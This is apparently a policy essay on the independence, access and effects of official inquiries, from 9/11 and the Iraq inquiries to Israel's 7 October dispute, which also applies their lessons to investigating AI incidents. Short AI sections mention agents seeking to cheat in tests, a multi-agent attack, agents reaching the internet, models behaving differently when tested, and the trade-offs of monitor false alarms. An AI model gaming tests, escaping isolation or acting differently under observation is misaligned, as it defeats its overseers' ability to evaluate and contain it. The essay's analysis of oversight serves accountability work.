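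False alarms are the best-known example of this trade-off. Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. David Elazar, the chief of staff whom the Agranat Commission later blamed, had taken the threat in May seriously, and no attack came. According to Betts, Elazar lost credibility as a result, so he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when war was coming. A more sensitive warning system would have produced more false alarms like the one in May, and commanders might have become even less willing to listen.

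Someone who never raises an alarm can have an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him with predictions of war, and he always told them they were wrong, but he was mistaken only twice.

In a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts divides the causes of failure into foreign adversaries, faults in organisations, and limits that come with being human or with the work itself. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, notes that most of the public debate is about faults in organisations. Better organisation can't remove the limits in the third group. As Betts puts it, "cognition cannot be altered by legislation". The Silberman-Robb Commission wanted more centres where analysts from different agencies would work together, but Betts warned that such centres reduce the number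 of competing analyses and can become new places for information to get stuck.

Betts favours small reforms over radical ones, according to Steven Aftergood in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). For example, Betts suggests including a talented non-specialist in every major assessment to argue that the future may differ sharply from the past.

But an agency could use his argument to describe any particular failure as inevitable. Some mistakes also have simple remedies. The CIA could have put two known members of al-Qaeda on a watchlist with little effort and few additional false alarms. Betts gives investigators a good reason to estimate the drawbacks of each recommendation, but not to stop making recommendations.

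### Posner on the 9/11 Commission's remedy

Posner reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report for the *New York Times* in August 2004 and published a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, the next year. He accepted that the commission had found missed opportunities, but he thought its narrative mainly showed how hard it is to prevent a kind of attack that has never happened before. He saw any government failure as mostly one of management, such as the FBI's poor record on counterterrorism.

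Four of the 9/11 Commission's five main recommendations begin with "unifying", including those for a new intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre. The commissioners had shown that agencies didn't share what they knew. Posner objected that this didn't establish that putting one person above all the agencies would make them share, or that the benefits would outweigh the loss of independent points of view. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) quotes his prediction that the change would lead to infighting, tangled lines of command and lower morale.

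Posner blamed the way the commission worked. *Dissecting the 9-11 Commission Report*, a blog post by The Key Monk (2004), quotes much of his *Times* review. In the review, Posner argued that the commission should have investigated the attacks without also proposing reforms, and should have waited until after the presidential election to publish. He also distrusted its unanimity, because he thought five Republicans and five Democrats could agree only if they blamed the Clinton and Bush administrations equally, whatever they privately believed.

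Two attacks in 2009 tested the new arrangements. In December Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit, but it failed to detonate properly. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) reports that analysts at both the CIA and the new National Counterterrorism Center had access to information about him. The staff responsible for watchlists didn't search all the available databases, and nobody combined the information. This supports Posner, because the information had reached the centre that was supposed to combine it, and the failure was managerial.

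The other attack supports the commission, because it showed that poor information sharing was still a problem eight years after 9/11. Nidal Hasan, an army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Reports at the time indicated that he had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, and that not every agency had this information. The government issued new guidelines on sharing and keeping terrorism data in 2012, partly in response to these two cases.

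The House Intelligence Committee thinks the centre has improved since then and now works well. It adds that many of the centre's successes probably go unreported because publicity would expose the agencies' sources and methods. That is a fair point, and Jervis makes the same one about skewed samples. But it means the public has to trust the committee that oversees the agencies, because outsiders can't count the plots the agencies stopped.

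### Advice that nobody took

Zegart (2007) studied the reforms that governments don't adopt, which far outnumber the adopted ones covered by Posner's objection. *Spying Blind* examines twelve unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001 by commissions, think tanks and parts of the government. These studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence.

| What happened to the 340 by 11 September 2001 | Number | Share |
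|---|---|---|
| No action | 268 | 79% |
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented, but to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |

The studies largely agreed. About 84% of the intelligence recommendations dealt with four problems: staffing and information sharing, coordination between agencies, unclear priorities, and too little intelligence from human sources. Congress's inquiry and the 9/11 Commission later found the same four problems.

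Zegart explains the inaction in three ways:

- **The agencies.** Organisations hold on to their routines and cultures. In the late 1990s the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered that officials must work in another agency before promotion to senior posts. Every agency ignored the order, including the CIA, which Tenet ran.
- **Politicians' incentives.** Presidents and members of Congress have little to gain from reorganising agencies whose work voters rarely see, and a fight with those agencies can cost them a lot.
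- **Fragmented government.** Power over intelligence is so divided that many people can block a change. Tenet was nominally in charge of all the agencies but controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget. The defence secretary controlled the rest.

The Defense Department's success in weakening the new intelligence director after 9/11 fits this explanation too. Zegart expected these obstacles to survive the attacks.

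Zegart's count probably makes the record look worse than it was. The twelve studies overlapped, so if several proposed similar reforms and the government adopted none, she counted each as a separate failure. Some of their recommendations also conflicted. Nine studies called for more aggressive use of human sources and one called for less, so no government could have followed them all. Zegart also points out that some of the ideas look short-sighted now and that governments sometimes appoint commissions to delay action.

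Her evidence is also a problem for the other sceptics. A report written in 1996 can't have been shaped by hindsight about 2001, yet several such reports described the weaknesses that the later inquiries blamed. Jervis's test still applies, however. Under the same fragmented system, the FBI stopped a plot to bomb New York landmarks in 1993, and a customs agent caught a man on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999. Fragmentation may have made the 9/11 attacks harder to stop, but it can't be the whole explanation.

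### How defenders of inquiries can reply

Inquiries can also study successes, but that doesn't remove the politics. In *The Politics of Postmortems*, the historian Max Holland examines the reviews that American officials held in 1962 and 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, which counts as an intelligence success. The officials still disagreed and bargained hard over what to write. Holland considers such reviews necessary but warns that they can be as flawed as the events they examine.

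Comparisons are often easier to make in engineering. *Telling the wrong story*, a blog post about how people explain software failures, discusses a September 2025 outage at the Australian phone company Optus, in which a firewall upgrade disrupted calls to the emergency services. Engineers had already completed 15 of the 18 planned upgrades successfully, so an investigator can ask what was different about the one that failed. If the engineers had skipped the same check in all 16 upgrades, the check may still be worth adding, but its absence doesn't explain why this one failed.

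Near misses help in the same way. Comparing United's narrow escape in Virginia in 1974 with the TWA crash that followed could show what saved the United crew as well as what caused the crash.

Defenders can also say that Zegart stopped counting too early. The Hart-Rudman report was one of the twelve studies she examined, and Congress took up its main proposal after the attacks. Several of the studies had objected to a 1995 rule that made it harder for the CIA to recruit informants suspected of human rights abuses, and the rule stayed in force until after the attacks. Advice that a government ignores can therefore still be useful after the next crisis, although its purpose was to prevent that crisis.

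The last reply is that a public account is valuable even if nothing changes. Jervis himself defended the Chilcot report this way. He thought such an inquiry should set out the record and reach sensible judgements, and he was reassured that scholars in an open society had already worked out most of the story. He also thought it significant that the report showed how far Tony Blair had bypassed the cabinet, which seems to have surprised the British public more than it did him. This is a good defence of inquiries as a form of accountability, but it doesn't help a government that has promised to prevent another such failure.

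### Which objections apply to AI

Reruns answer much of Jervis's objection when the failure involves AI. For example, someone with access to OpenAI's models could repeat the July tests without the impossible tasks and count how often the agents still looked for ways to cheat. That would be an experiment, so it could find causes present in every run, as Volvo's simulations did.

Rerunning a model may not reproduce the failure. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 reruns won't show it, and an investigator would need around 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The July attack involved hundreds of agents influencing one another through a message board, so running one agent alone wouldn't reproduce it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test.

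Investigators cannot rerun the decisions that staff made. In hindsight, OpenAI's on-call employees made a serious mistake when they advised against stopping the test after the alert on 27 June. But a fair judgement depends on how many similar alerts they had seen that turned out to be harmless, which is the number in the successes column of the table.

Kern and colleagues suggest reducing hindsight bias by having people identify signals before anyone knows the outcome. Investigators could adapt this by mixing the June alert with alerts from ordinary weeks and giving them to experienced engineers who haven't heard about the attack. If most of them would have stopped the test, the criticism of the staff is fair. If hardly any would have, the company should change the information in its alerts. Investigators would ideally do this before the company announces what happened, because engineers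 who haven't heard about the attack would be hard to find afterwards.

Betts's point about false alarms applies fully to AI monitors. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every true alarm, and staff may start to ignore it. But unlike the Israeli army, AI companies can measure the false alarm rate in advance by trying a monitor on old transcripts. Pausing a test also usually costs far less than mobilising for war, so they can act on weaker evidence.

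Posner's objection partly applies. Investigators can test a technical fix before recommending it, for example by checking whether stricter isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching the internet, but they can't do that for a new safety committee or a rule about who may halt a test. For those, they would have to explain exactly how the change would have altered a decision in the case they investigated, which Posner thought the 9/11 Commission had failed to do.

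The obstacles Zegart describes take a different form inside a company. A chief executive can order a change without asking Congress and controls the whole budget, which Tenet never did. But employees can still ignore the order, and the company may fall behind its rivals if a safety measure slows it down. Changes that have to bind every company need legislation, which would have to pass through the same divided government that did not act on 268 recommendations.

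## Does independence change what an inquiry finds and achieves?

The three researchers who studied OpenAI's agents in August 2026 worked for other organisations and wrote their own report. But OpenAI had invited them, negotiated their questions and could remove confidential material. Whether that counts as independent depends on which of five things people mean by the word:

1. Appointment: who chooses the investigators.
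2. Money: who pays for the work.
3. Staff: who does the research and drafting, and where those people normally work.
4. Terms of reference: who decides which questions the inquiry may ask.
5. Publication: who decides what the public sees, and when.

People who demand an independent inquiry usually expect it to lead to reform, because they think outsiders will expose faults that insiders would excuse. A rival view is that independence mainly makes the public trust the report, while reform depends on cooperation from the people who have to carry it out. If so, an inquiry run by insiders could lead to more reform than one run by outsiders, even if fewer people believed its findings.

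### Three British inquiries into Iraq

In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, which claimed that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials that agrees on the government's intelligence assessments, took responsibility for the dossier's contents. After the invasion a BBC journalist, Andrew Gilligan, reported that the government had "sexed up" the dossier. His source was the weapons expert David Kelly, who died in July 2003, soon after the press learned his name.

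Three inquiries followed. Lord Hutton investigated Kelly's death, Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence, and Sir John Chilcot examined Britain's whole involvement in the war.

| | Hutton (2003 to 2004) | Butler (2004) | Chilcot (2009 to 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Government chose a senior judge | Blair chose five privy counsellors | Gordon Brown chose five people, all privy counsellors |
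| Money | Government | Government | Government |
| Staff | Civil servants and barristers | Civil servants supplied by the Cabinet Office | Civil servants |
| Terms of reference | Government; narrow | Government; limited to intelligence | Government; very broad |
| Publication | Hutton, who put most of the evidence online during the hearings | Committee wrote a public report but heard evidence in private | Inquiry wrote the report, but officials decided which secret documents it could quote |

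Privy counsellors are formal advisers to the monarch, and governments traditionally trust them with secrets. The government appointed and paid for all three inquiries, so comparing them can't show whether independent appointment or funding matters. The inquiries differed mainly in their terms of reference and in how much of their work they did in public.

### Hutton: a judge with a narrow question

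The government asked Hutton to "urgently conduct an investigation into the circumstances surrounding the death of Dr Kelly". He decided that this covered the BBC's accusation of deliberate deception but not the reliability of the intelligence, which he called a separate issue. BASIC (2018), a security think tank, notes that he therefore did not address the failure to find any chemical or biological weapons in Iraq.

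Hutton reported in January 2004, clearing the government of wrongdoing and strongly criticising the BBC, whose chairman and director-general both left that week. Many people thought he had been far too kind to the government. *The Independent* left most of its front page blank and asked whether the report was a whitewash. Hutton was a judge with no obvious reason to protect Blair, but his personal independence wasn't enough to make people trust his conclusions.

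The evidence he published was much more useful. The historian Peter Hennessy (2004), in *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad*, thought that the transcripts of Hutton's hearings, together with Butler's report, revealed more about the workings of British government than historians had ever seen. For example, Blair's chief of staff testified that Downing Street held an average of 17 meetings a day and took minutes at only three. Reform needed both the public hearing, which revealed the problem, and a senior insider, the head of the civil service, who ordered a return to minute-taking after the report.

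The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had more formal independence than the Hutton inquiry but learned much less. In June 2003 it investigated the decision to go to war. MPs don't owe their committee seats to ministers, and the committee chose its own subject. But Hennessy describes a "yawning gap" between what it could obtain and what Hutton's lawyers could, and the committee later published a report complaining that the government hadn't cooperated.

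### Butler: insiders investigating insiders

Butler had been Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, under three prime ministers, including Blair. The other four members of his committee were Chilcot (also a retired senior official), a former head of the armed forces and two MPs. Both MPs also sat on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which had already reported on the same intelligence. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because of the inquiry's limited terms of reference, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). The Conservatives later withdrew their support, but their MP stayed on Butler's committee.

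Sir David Omand, who coordinated security and intelligence at the Cabinet Office, gave the committee its offices and staff. It met 36 times in five months and heard 47 witnesses in private. The committee relied on the top official in each department to certify that it had received all the relevant policy papers. On paper, this arrangement looks designed to produce a lenient report.

But the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contains serious criticism. The committee asked the agencies for a full list of the intelligence behind each JIC assessment, including reports that the agencies had rejected. It then compared this intelligence with the assessments, and the assessments with the dossier, to see where doubts had disappeared.

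It found that the JIC had left its warnings about thin evidence out of the dossier, so readers might think the intelligence was firmer than it was. The dossier also omitted that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the aluminium tubes it had bought substantially before it could use them to enrich uranium. The JIC should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining that it was believed to refer to battlefield weapons. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had also failed to check some of its human sources properly.

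The members of the Butler review had spent their careers in government, so they knew which papers to request and how an official might lose a caveat between drafts. They were much softer on individuals. They hoped that John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC, would still take up his new job as head of SIS. In 2007 Butler told the House of Lords that Blair had been disingenuous about the strength of the intelligence, which he had not said in the report. Opponents of the war had complained in 2004 that the report held nobody responsible, and Butler's later comment suggests that their complaint had some merit.

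### What changed after Butler

Blair told Parliament on the day of publication that the government fully accepted the report's conclusions (Hansard (2004) records the statement). Omand, who had housed the inquiry and given evidence to it, then set up a group of senior officials to carry them out. In March 2005 the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), an account of that work, described these changes:

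| What Butler found | What the government did |
|---|---|
| SIS checked its sources poorly | Appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of its reports |
| SIS kept a key report from the defence experts best able to judge it | Agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people |
| Readers couldn't tell how much evidence supported a judgement | Added a box to each JIC assessment describing the evidence |
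| The staff who draft JIC assessments might lack the capacity to question reports fully | Decided to expand that staff by about a third and create a permanent team to challenge assessments |
| Analysts needed a clearer career structure | Created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to oversee training, methods and careers |
| The dossier mixed assessment with advocacy | Promised to keep the government's case separate from the JIC's assessment |

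The JIC also began to record minority views in its minutes, and its chairman would add a note to the front of an assessment if members couldn't agree. The government declined some suggestions. For example, it saw no need for a separate scientific adviser in the Cabinet Office because it already had a chief scientific adviser.

Most of these were modest changes that intelligence officials could make themselves, and several have lasted. The professional head's post still exists under a slightly different name, and its holder issues a standard scale for words such as "likely" and "highly likely". The changes were tested publicly in August 2013, when David Cameron's government wanted Parliament to support military action in Syria. The government published a letter from the JIC's chairman, who judged it highly likely that the Syrian regime had carried out a chemical attack, but admitted that the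 JIC could see no obvious trigger for it. The government made its legal case in a separate document, and MPs voted against action.

The government didn't follow Butler's preference for keeping the JIC's name off public documents. But it kept the caveats and separated the intelligence from the argument for war, which corrected the main failures of 2002. Butler's committee of insiders achieved more lasting reform than most intelligence inquiries.

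Butler's criticism of Blair's informal way of governing is harder to assess. Officials had written good papers on Iraq, but the cabinet had not discussed them. Blair promised that any similar group of ministers and officials would operate as a formal cabinet committee in future. Keeping that promise depended on the prime minister's habits, and Butler's committee could not hold him to it.

### Chilcot: broad terms and a long wait

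Gordon Brown announced the Chilcot Inquiry in June 2009 and wanted it to meet in private, but he gave way within days after an outcry. Its terms covered the period from summer 2001 to July 2009, including how the government decided to invade Iraq and how it ran the occupation. The public hearings ended in February 2011, but the report did not appear until July 2016, partly because of disputes with the government over documents.

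Chilcot concluded that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat, that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that planning for the aftermath was wholly inadequate. He also went further than Butler on the dossier. In its foreword, Blair had written that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot thought the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

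Many critics of the war had expected another whitewash and were surprised by the severity of Chilcot's report. Yet Chilcot was as much an insider as Butler, had served on Butler's committee, and was also appointed by a prime minister. Unlike Butler, he could examine the decision to go to war, took testimony in public, and published many of the documents. His report was better received, probably more because of these differences than because of how he was appointed.

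However, a good reception is weak evidence that the public trusted an inquiry. By 2016 most people already thought the war had been a mistake, and Chilcot largely agreed with them. Hutton had told a sceptical public that the government was in the right. If their findings had been reversed, people might have praised Hutton's independence and mocked Chilcot's.

Chilcot's report led to few changes in intelligence assessment. The Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook to help staff question military plans, and officials drew up a checklist for decisions about using force. Butler had reported 12 years earlier, so the agencies had already made the obvious improvements. The few changes after Chilcot's report therefore don't show that Butler's method was better at producing reform.

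### The two American inquiries

The United States also held two inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee was independent of the President in its appointment, funding, staff and terms of reference, but the CIA decided which secrets it could publish. President Bush created the Silberman-Robb Commission, chose its members and wrote its mandate. He asked it to examine the agencies' work but did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

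Despite these differences, the Senate committee and the Silberman-Robb commission reached similar conclusions about the agencies, so presidential appointment made little difference to the findings on the technical failure. In July 2004 the committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously endorsed a report that found most of the main pre-war judgements overstated or unsupported. The following March, Silberman-Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of those judgements. Both inquiries reported finding no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their views.

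Independence mattered more for the question of what politicians had done with the intelligence. Silberman-Robb never answered it. The Senate committee had the power to answer it but left it for a second phase, so BASIC considered the 2004 report only a partial picture. The committee did not publish its main comparison of officials' statements with the intelligence until June 2008, after Democrats had taken control of the Senate. The committee found that the intelligence had generally supported claims about weapons, but not suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. All the Democrats and only two Republicans endorsed the 2008 report.

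A president can keep a question out of an inquiry's terms of reference, and a party that controls a committee can postpone a question until the answer can no longer affect an election. But the narrower Silberman-Robb report may have been easier for the White House to act on because it blamed the agencies and not the President. Bush endorsed 70 of its 74 recommendations.

### Israel's dispute over 7 October

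Israel has no official inquiry into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, largely because its politicians can't agree on who should appoint one. Less than three weeks after the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised that "everyone will have to provide answers, including me", but said this should wait until after the war. Yonatan (2026) reports in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that he is the only senior leader in office that day who hasn't endorsed a state commission of inquiry. The former defence minister and the former heads of the army, military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service have all endorsed one.

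The Agranat Commission was an earlier state commission of inquiry. By law the government decides whether to set up a state commission, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Netanyahu's government had spent years fighting the court over its powers and did not trust its president, Yitzhak Amit, to choose the members. In July 2026 the governing coalition proposed a different kind of inquiry. It would have six members, and 80 of the 120 members of parliament would have to approve them (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

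A balanced appointment rule offers little protection if one side can proceed without the other. The coalition's inquiry had a rule that sounded like the party balance that helped the 9/11 Commission, but it could work with only three of its six members, so it could proceed without anyone the opposition had chosen. The opposition called the inquiry a whitewash and boycotted the vote.

The courts didn't settle the matter either. In September, the High Court put off ruling on petitions for a state commission until after the election and told the government to report back by 15 January 2027, according to Bendel (2026) on the Hebrew news site Ynet.

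The election on 27 October gave neither main candidate a clear majority. Karni's *Eisenkot plans Knesset takeover to establish October 7 state inquiry* (2026) reported that Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who leads the Yashar party, planned to establish the inquiry through parliament without waiting for a government vote. His party's bill passed a preliminary reading by 65 votes to 50 on 25 November. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) describes a five-member commission with a budget of seven million shekels, which would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill needs three more readings.

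The parties also disagree about the terms of reference. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026) reports that Amit would appoint the members, who would investigate events from the 2014 Gaza war onward. Netanyahu's party, Likud, wants the inquiry to go back to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. Starting in 2014 would expose Eisenkot's record as army chief from 2015 to 2019, which counts in the bill's favour. But the bill would also cover alleged foreign involvement in the prime minister's office, which is clearly aimed at Netanyahu.

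In November Netanyahu reportedly demanded that there be no state inquiry during a unity government's term. On 4 December he offered for the first time to accept one, if both sides agreed on the judge to lead it. Yashar replied that Netanyahu's team had said something different in private (i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026)). Eisenkot is still trying to form a government, and no commission exists.

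Israelis have had other investigations in the meantime. The army published its own in February 2025 and admitted that it had drastically underestimated Hamas. But it covered only the military, and The Irish Times' *Israeli political leaders still in denial about responsibility* (2025) quotes a former defence minister, Moshe Yaalon, complaining that "an entire layer" was missing. A civilian commission, which worked throughout 2024 as a protest against the government's refusal, was almost completely independent but had no official powers. Neither investigation gave the country an account that most people accept. Ynet's *The October 7 failure was strategic, military and tactical* argues that the lack of one has left room for theories about betrayal from within.

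Israel had fixed the appointment rules decades before the attack, but the government being investigated could still refuse to start the inquiry. An AI law that fixes appointment rules in advance could easily have the same flaw. It would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the government or the company, such as a defined level of harm or a vote by a minority of legislators.

### Does independence lead to reform or to trust?

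Greater independence has not reliably led to more reform. Butler's committee of insiders changed British intelligence assessment more than Hutton or Chilcot did. Bush adopted most of the proposals from a commission he had appointed. Tama's larger study also found that executive commissions achieved more on average than those Congress created.

The rival view explains these cases better, but it doesn't fit all of them. The 9/11 Commission won a new intelligence director even though the White House at first resisted the idea and the Defense Department objected to giving the post much power. The White House also imposed a new national security branch on the FBI over its director's opposition. Reform needs cooperation from whoever has the final say, but public pressure can sometimes force that person to cooperate. Independence therefore plays an indirect role, because the public is more likely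 to press for proposals from people it trusts.

Independence doesn't reliably produce trust either. The president of Israel's Supreme Court chose the Agranat Commission's members, and many Israelis were still furious that it had spared the ministers. As with Hutton, the anger was mostly about whom the commission had declined to judge. Of the five parts, the terms of reference had the clearest effect on what these inquiries found, and publication let outsiders check the findings. Appointment mattered most when those choosing the members were also possible targets, as in Israel.

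Insiders are therefore a reasonable choice for technical repairs that the organisation is willing to make, but not for investigating the leaders who appointed them.

### How the AI arrangements compare

The same five parts apply to AI. In this table, "company" means the company under investigation controls that part, "outside" means it doesn't, and "shared" means both sides have some control or contribute.

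| | OpenAI's own investigation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | UK Commons committee | Markey's proposed US board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Company | Company | Outside | Outside |
| Money | Company | Shared | Outside | Outside |
| Staff | Company | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Terms of reference | Company | Shared | Outside | Outside |
| Publication | Company | Shared | Outside | Outside, if it works like the NTSB |

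Adding up the scores would be misleading because the parts of independence don't matter equally. The METR and Redwood team had its own staff and took no fee, but its terms excluded the company's safeguards and the company's response to the early warnings. The Hutton inquiry had the same weakness, in that capable investigators answered a limited question when the public most wanted the answer to a different one.

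The Commons committee scores best in the table, but the Foreign Affairs Committee of 2003 would score just as well, and it couldn't get the evidence. Markey's board would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the White House, since the President would nominate its members. That could matter if the failure involved a government agency's own AI system.

### Evidence that would settle the question

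It is hard to isolate the effect of independence in historical cases because they also differed in other ways, such as the size of the disaster and whether an earlier inquiry had already led to the easy fixes. AI companies have enough smaller incidents to run a fairer comparison. METR documented 44 in a single study. Companies could agree to assign such incidents at random to either their own staff or outside investigators. Both groups would need the same access and deadlines, or differences in those could explain the results.

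A year later, a separate team could rerun the tests to see which repairs still worked. It should also record which recommendations the company had opposed at the start, because the two views differ most about those. If the outsiders' repairs worked better, the case that independence leads to reform would be much stronger. If both groups' repairs worked equally well and only the public's confidence differed, the rival view would be right, at least for small incidents.

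Measuring trust in an inquiry requires asking people before they know its findings. Researchers could describe the inquiry's five parts to a sample of the public, ask how much they would trust its findings, and ask again once it has reported. The useful answers would come from those who disliked the findings, since people readily trust an inquiry that agrees with them.

A trial using minor incidents couldn't show what happens when a chief executive's job is at stake. To find out, researchers would need to compare an outside inquiry with a company-run one into the same serious failure, both free to ask who approved the decision and why.

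## Access to documents, systems and witnesses

An inquiry that chooses its own subject can still fail if it can't get the evidence, as the Foreign Affairs Committee found in 2003. Investigators need to know that a record exists, get permission to read it, and get permission to publish enough of it to support their conclusions. The 9/11 Commission never learned that the CIA had taped interrogations, and most of its members couldn't read the President's intelligence briefings for themselves. Chilcot read almost everything he asked for, but then argued for years about what he could publish.

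### Missing records of the hijackings

The 9/11 Commission needed to know when air traffic controllers had told the military about each hijacking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had handed over all the relevant documents. Waterman (2003), in *9/11 panel issues first subpoena, to FAA*, reported that the commission then learned of tapes, statements, interview reports and internal assessments that the FAA had not handed over. The FAA blamed a misunderstanding and said it had supplied 150,000 pages and 230 hours of recordings. The commission had a similar problem with NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, and subpoenaed both organizations. According to the *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (November 2003), officials had assured the commission several times that NORAD's documents had all been produced, but its staff found that they hadn't.

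The records showed that the official account was wrong. The FAA told the military about United Flight 93 at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed, and never reported American Flight 77 as hijacked. The military had nine minutes' notice before the first hijacked plane crashed and no notice before the other three did. In May 2003, however, a retired NORAD colonel had testified that the FAA reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. If the commission had relied on that testimony, it might have spent its time asking why fighter pilots failed to intercept planes they had not been told about.

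*Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* (Zinser, 2006), by the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, traced one of the wrong times to an FAA executive. He or she had copied 9:24 from a military log entry about a different plane without checking the tail number. The mistake spread to the FAA's chronology, its website and its written answer to the commission. Zinser found no evidence that FAA officials had lied, although three executives learned of another error in that answer and never corrected it with the commission. The commission had left the inspectors general to determine whether officials had lied because it was about to close, and Zinser reported two years later.

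No subpoena could have filled one of the gaps. Before the attacks the FAA didn't record the telephone lines at its Washington operations centre.

### The President's daily briefs

The commission asked for several hundred articles from the President's Daily Brief, a highly classified intelligence summary. A commissioner told UPI (2003) that all the members had security clearances high enough to read them, but the White House still resisted. The 9/11 Commission announced the terms of a compromise on 20 November 2003:

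- Kean, Hamilton, Gorelick and the executive director, Philip Zelikow, could read a core group of the most important articles.
- Gorelick and Zelikow could read all the others and propose additions to the core group, but the White House had to agree to each one.
- Their notes stayed at the White House, which could also review their summary before the other commissioners saw it.

Commissioner Max Cleland, a former Democratic senator, said the investigation was "now compromised" (Democracy Now!, *9/11 Commissioners Protest White House Stonewalling*, 2003). Kean and Hamilton (2003), in *9/11 Panel*, replied that the President had never before let anyone outside the top of the executive branch see these documents. Congress's inquiry into the attacks had asked for them and received none.

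Asking in public then got the commission more than the agreement had. At a televised hearing on 8 April 2004, three commissioners asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to declassify the brief of 6 August 2001 (National Security Archive, 2004). The White House released it two days later. The commission printed it in its report, and could also state that more than 40 articles in the 2001 briefs before the attacks had concerned Osama bin Laden. The restrictions therefore seem to have done little harm to the findings. But seven of the ten commissioners signed a report that relied partly on documents they hadn't read, and they had no way to check what the summary left out.

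### The detainees and the destroyed tapes

The commission did worse when it tried to learn what captured members of al-Qaeda had said. *Interrogations and Recordings* (Zelikow 2007) reconstructs its requests from its files. In June 2003 the commission asked for reports from the interrogations of 40 named people, and it later added 78 more names. The reports contained less detail than the staff had expected, but CIA officials assured them that the reports left out nothing of substance from the original cables. In October the staff sent dozens of questions about the translation, the detainees' manner and how interrogators had dealt with contradictions, and got mostly general answers.

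The commission then asked to question seven detainees itself. CIA director George Tenet refused in December, arguing that this might disrupt the interrogations. The commission offered to watch through one-way glass instead. In January 2004 it gave in and agreed to let officials put its written questions to the detainees and relay the answers. None of the officials involved mentioned any recordings.

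The CIA had videotaped interrogations of two of the men the commission had named, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. It destroyed the 92 tapes in November 2005, 15 months after the commission closed. *Burn After Viewing* (2011) reports that the agency disclosed the destruction in December 2007 and maintained that it had acted lawfully. A spokesman told CBS News that the CIA had kept the tapes while the commission was active in case the commission asked for them. *Impeccable Timing* (Lederman, 2007) argued that destroying them during the inquiry would almost certainly have been a felony. Kean and Hamilton wrote that those who knew about the tapes and kept quiet had "obstructed our investigation" (quoted in Emptywheel's *9/11 Commission Decries Obstruction*, 2008). Unredacted's *Approving Torture and Destroying Documents* (2012) reports that the Justice Department declined to prosecute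 Jose Rodriguez, the senior officer responsible.

The CIA's spokesman suggested that the commission should have asked specifically for videotapes. This is a poor defence, because Hamilton had urged Tenet to hand over relevant documents even if nobody had requested them, and the deputy director confirmed in June 2004 that the agency had produced everything covered by the commission's formal requests. Butler's committee relied on similar assurances from British departments. A sworn inventory would be harder to evade, because a named official would have to list every recording and file the agency held on an event, including those it didn't plan to hand over.

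Two chapters of the commission's report rely heavily on the interrogations, and the commissioners warned that they couldn't judge the detainees' credibility for themselves. The tapes would have shown them that interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a strong reason to doubt what he and other detainees said. The tapes probably wouldn't have changed the main account of the plot, because much of it came from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who wasn't on them.

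### Chilcot and the notes to President Bush

A minister told MPs that Chilcot had total access to the British government's material from the start (Parallel Parliament, *Chilcot Inquiry and Parliamentary Accountability Debate*, 2016). Chilcot's difficulty was publishing it. He explained in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that his team had received more than 150,000 documents and wanted to use about 7,000 in the report, including cabinet minutes and 30 notes from Tony Blair to President Bush.

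The Cabinet Secretary had the final say on disclosure. The first Cabinet Secretary to consider the notes thought a British government should never publish such exchanges. Chilcot's team argued point by point with the next one, Sir Jeremy Heywood. They observed that retired politicians had already described many of the same matters in their memoirs, so secrecy would leave the public with a one-sided account. The two sides agreed on principles in May 2014 and on the details that September. Chilcot insisted that the government had acted in good faith and had not obstructed him.

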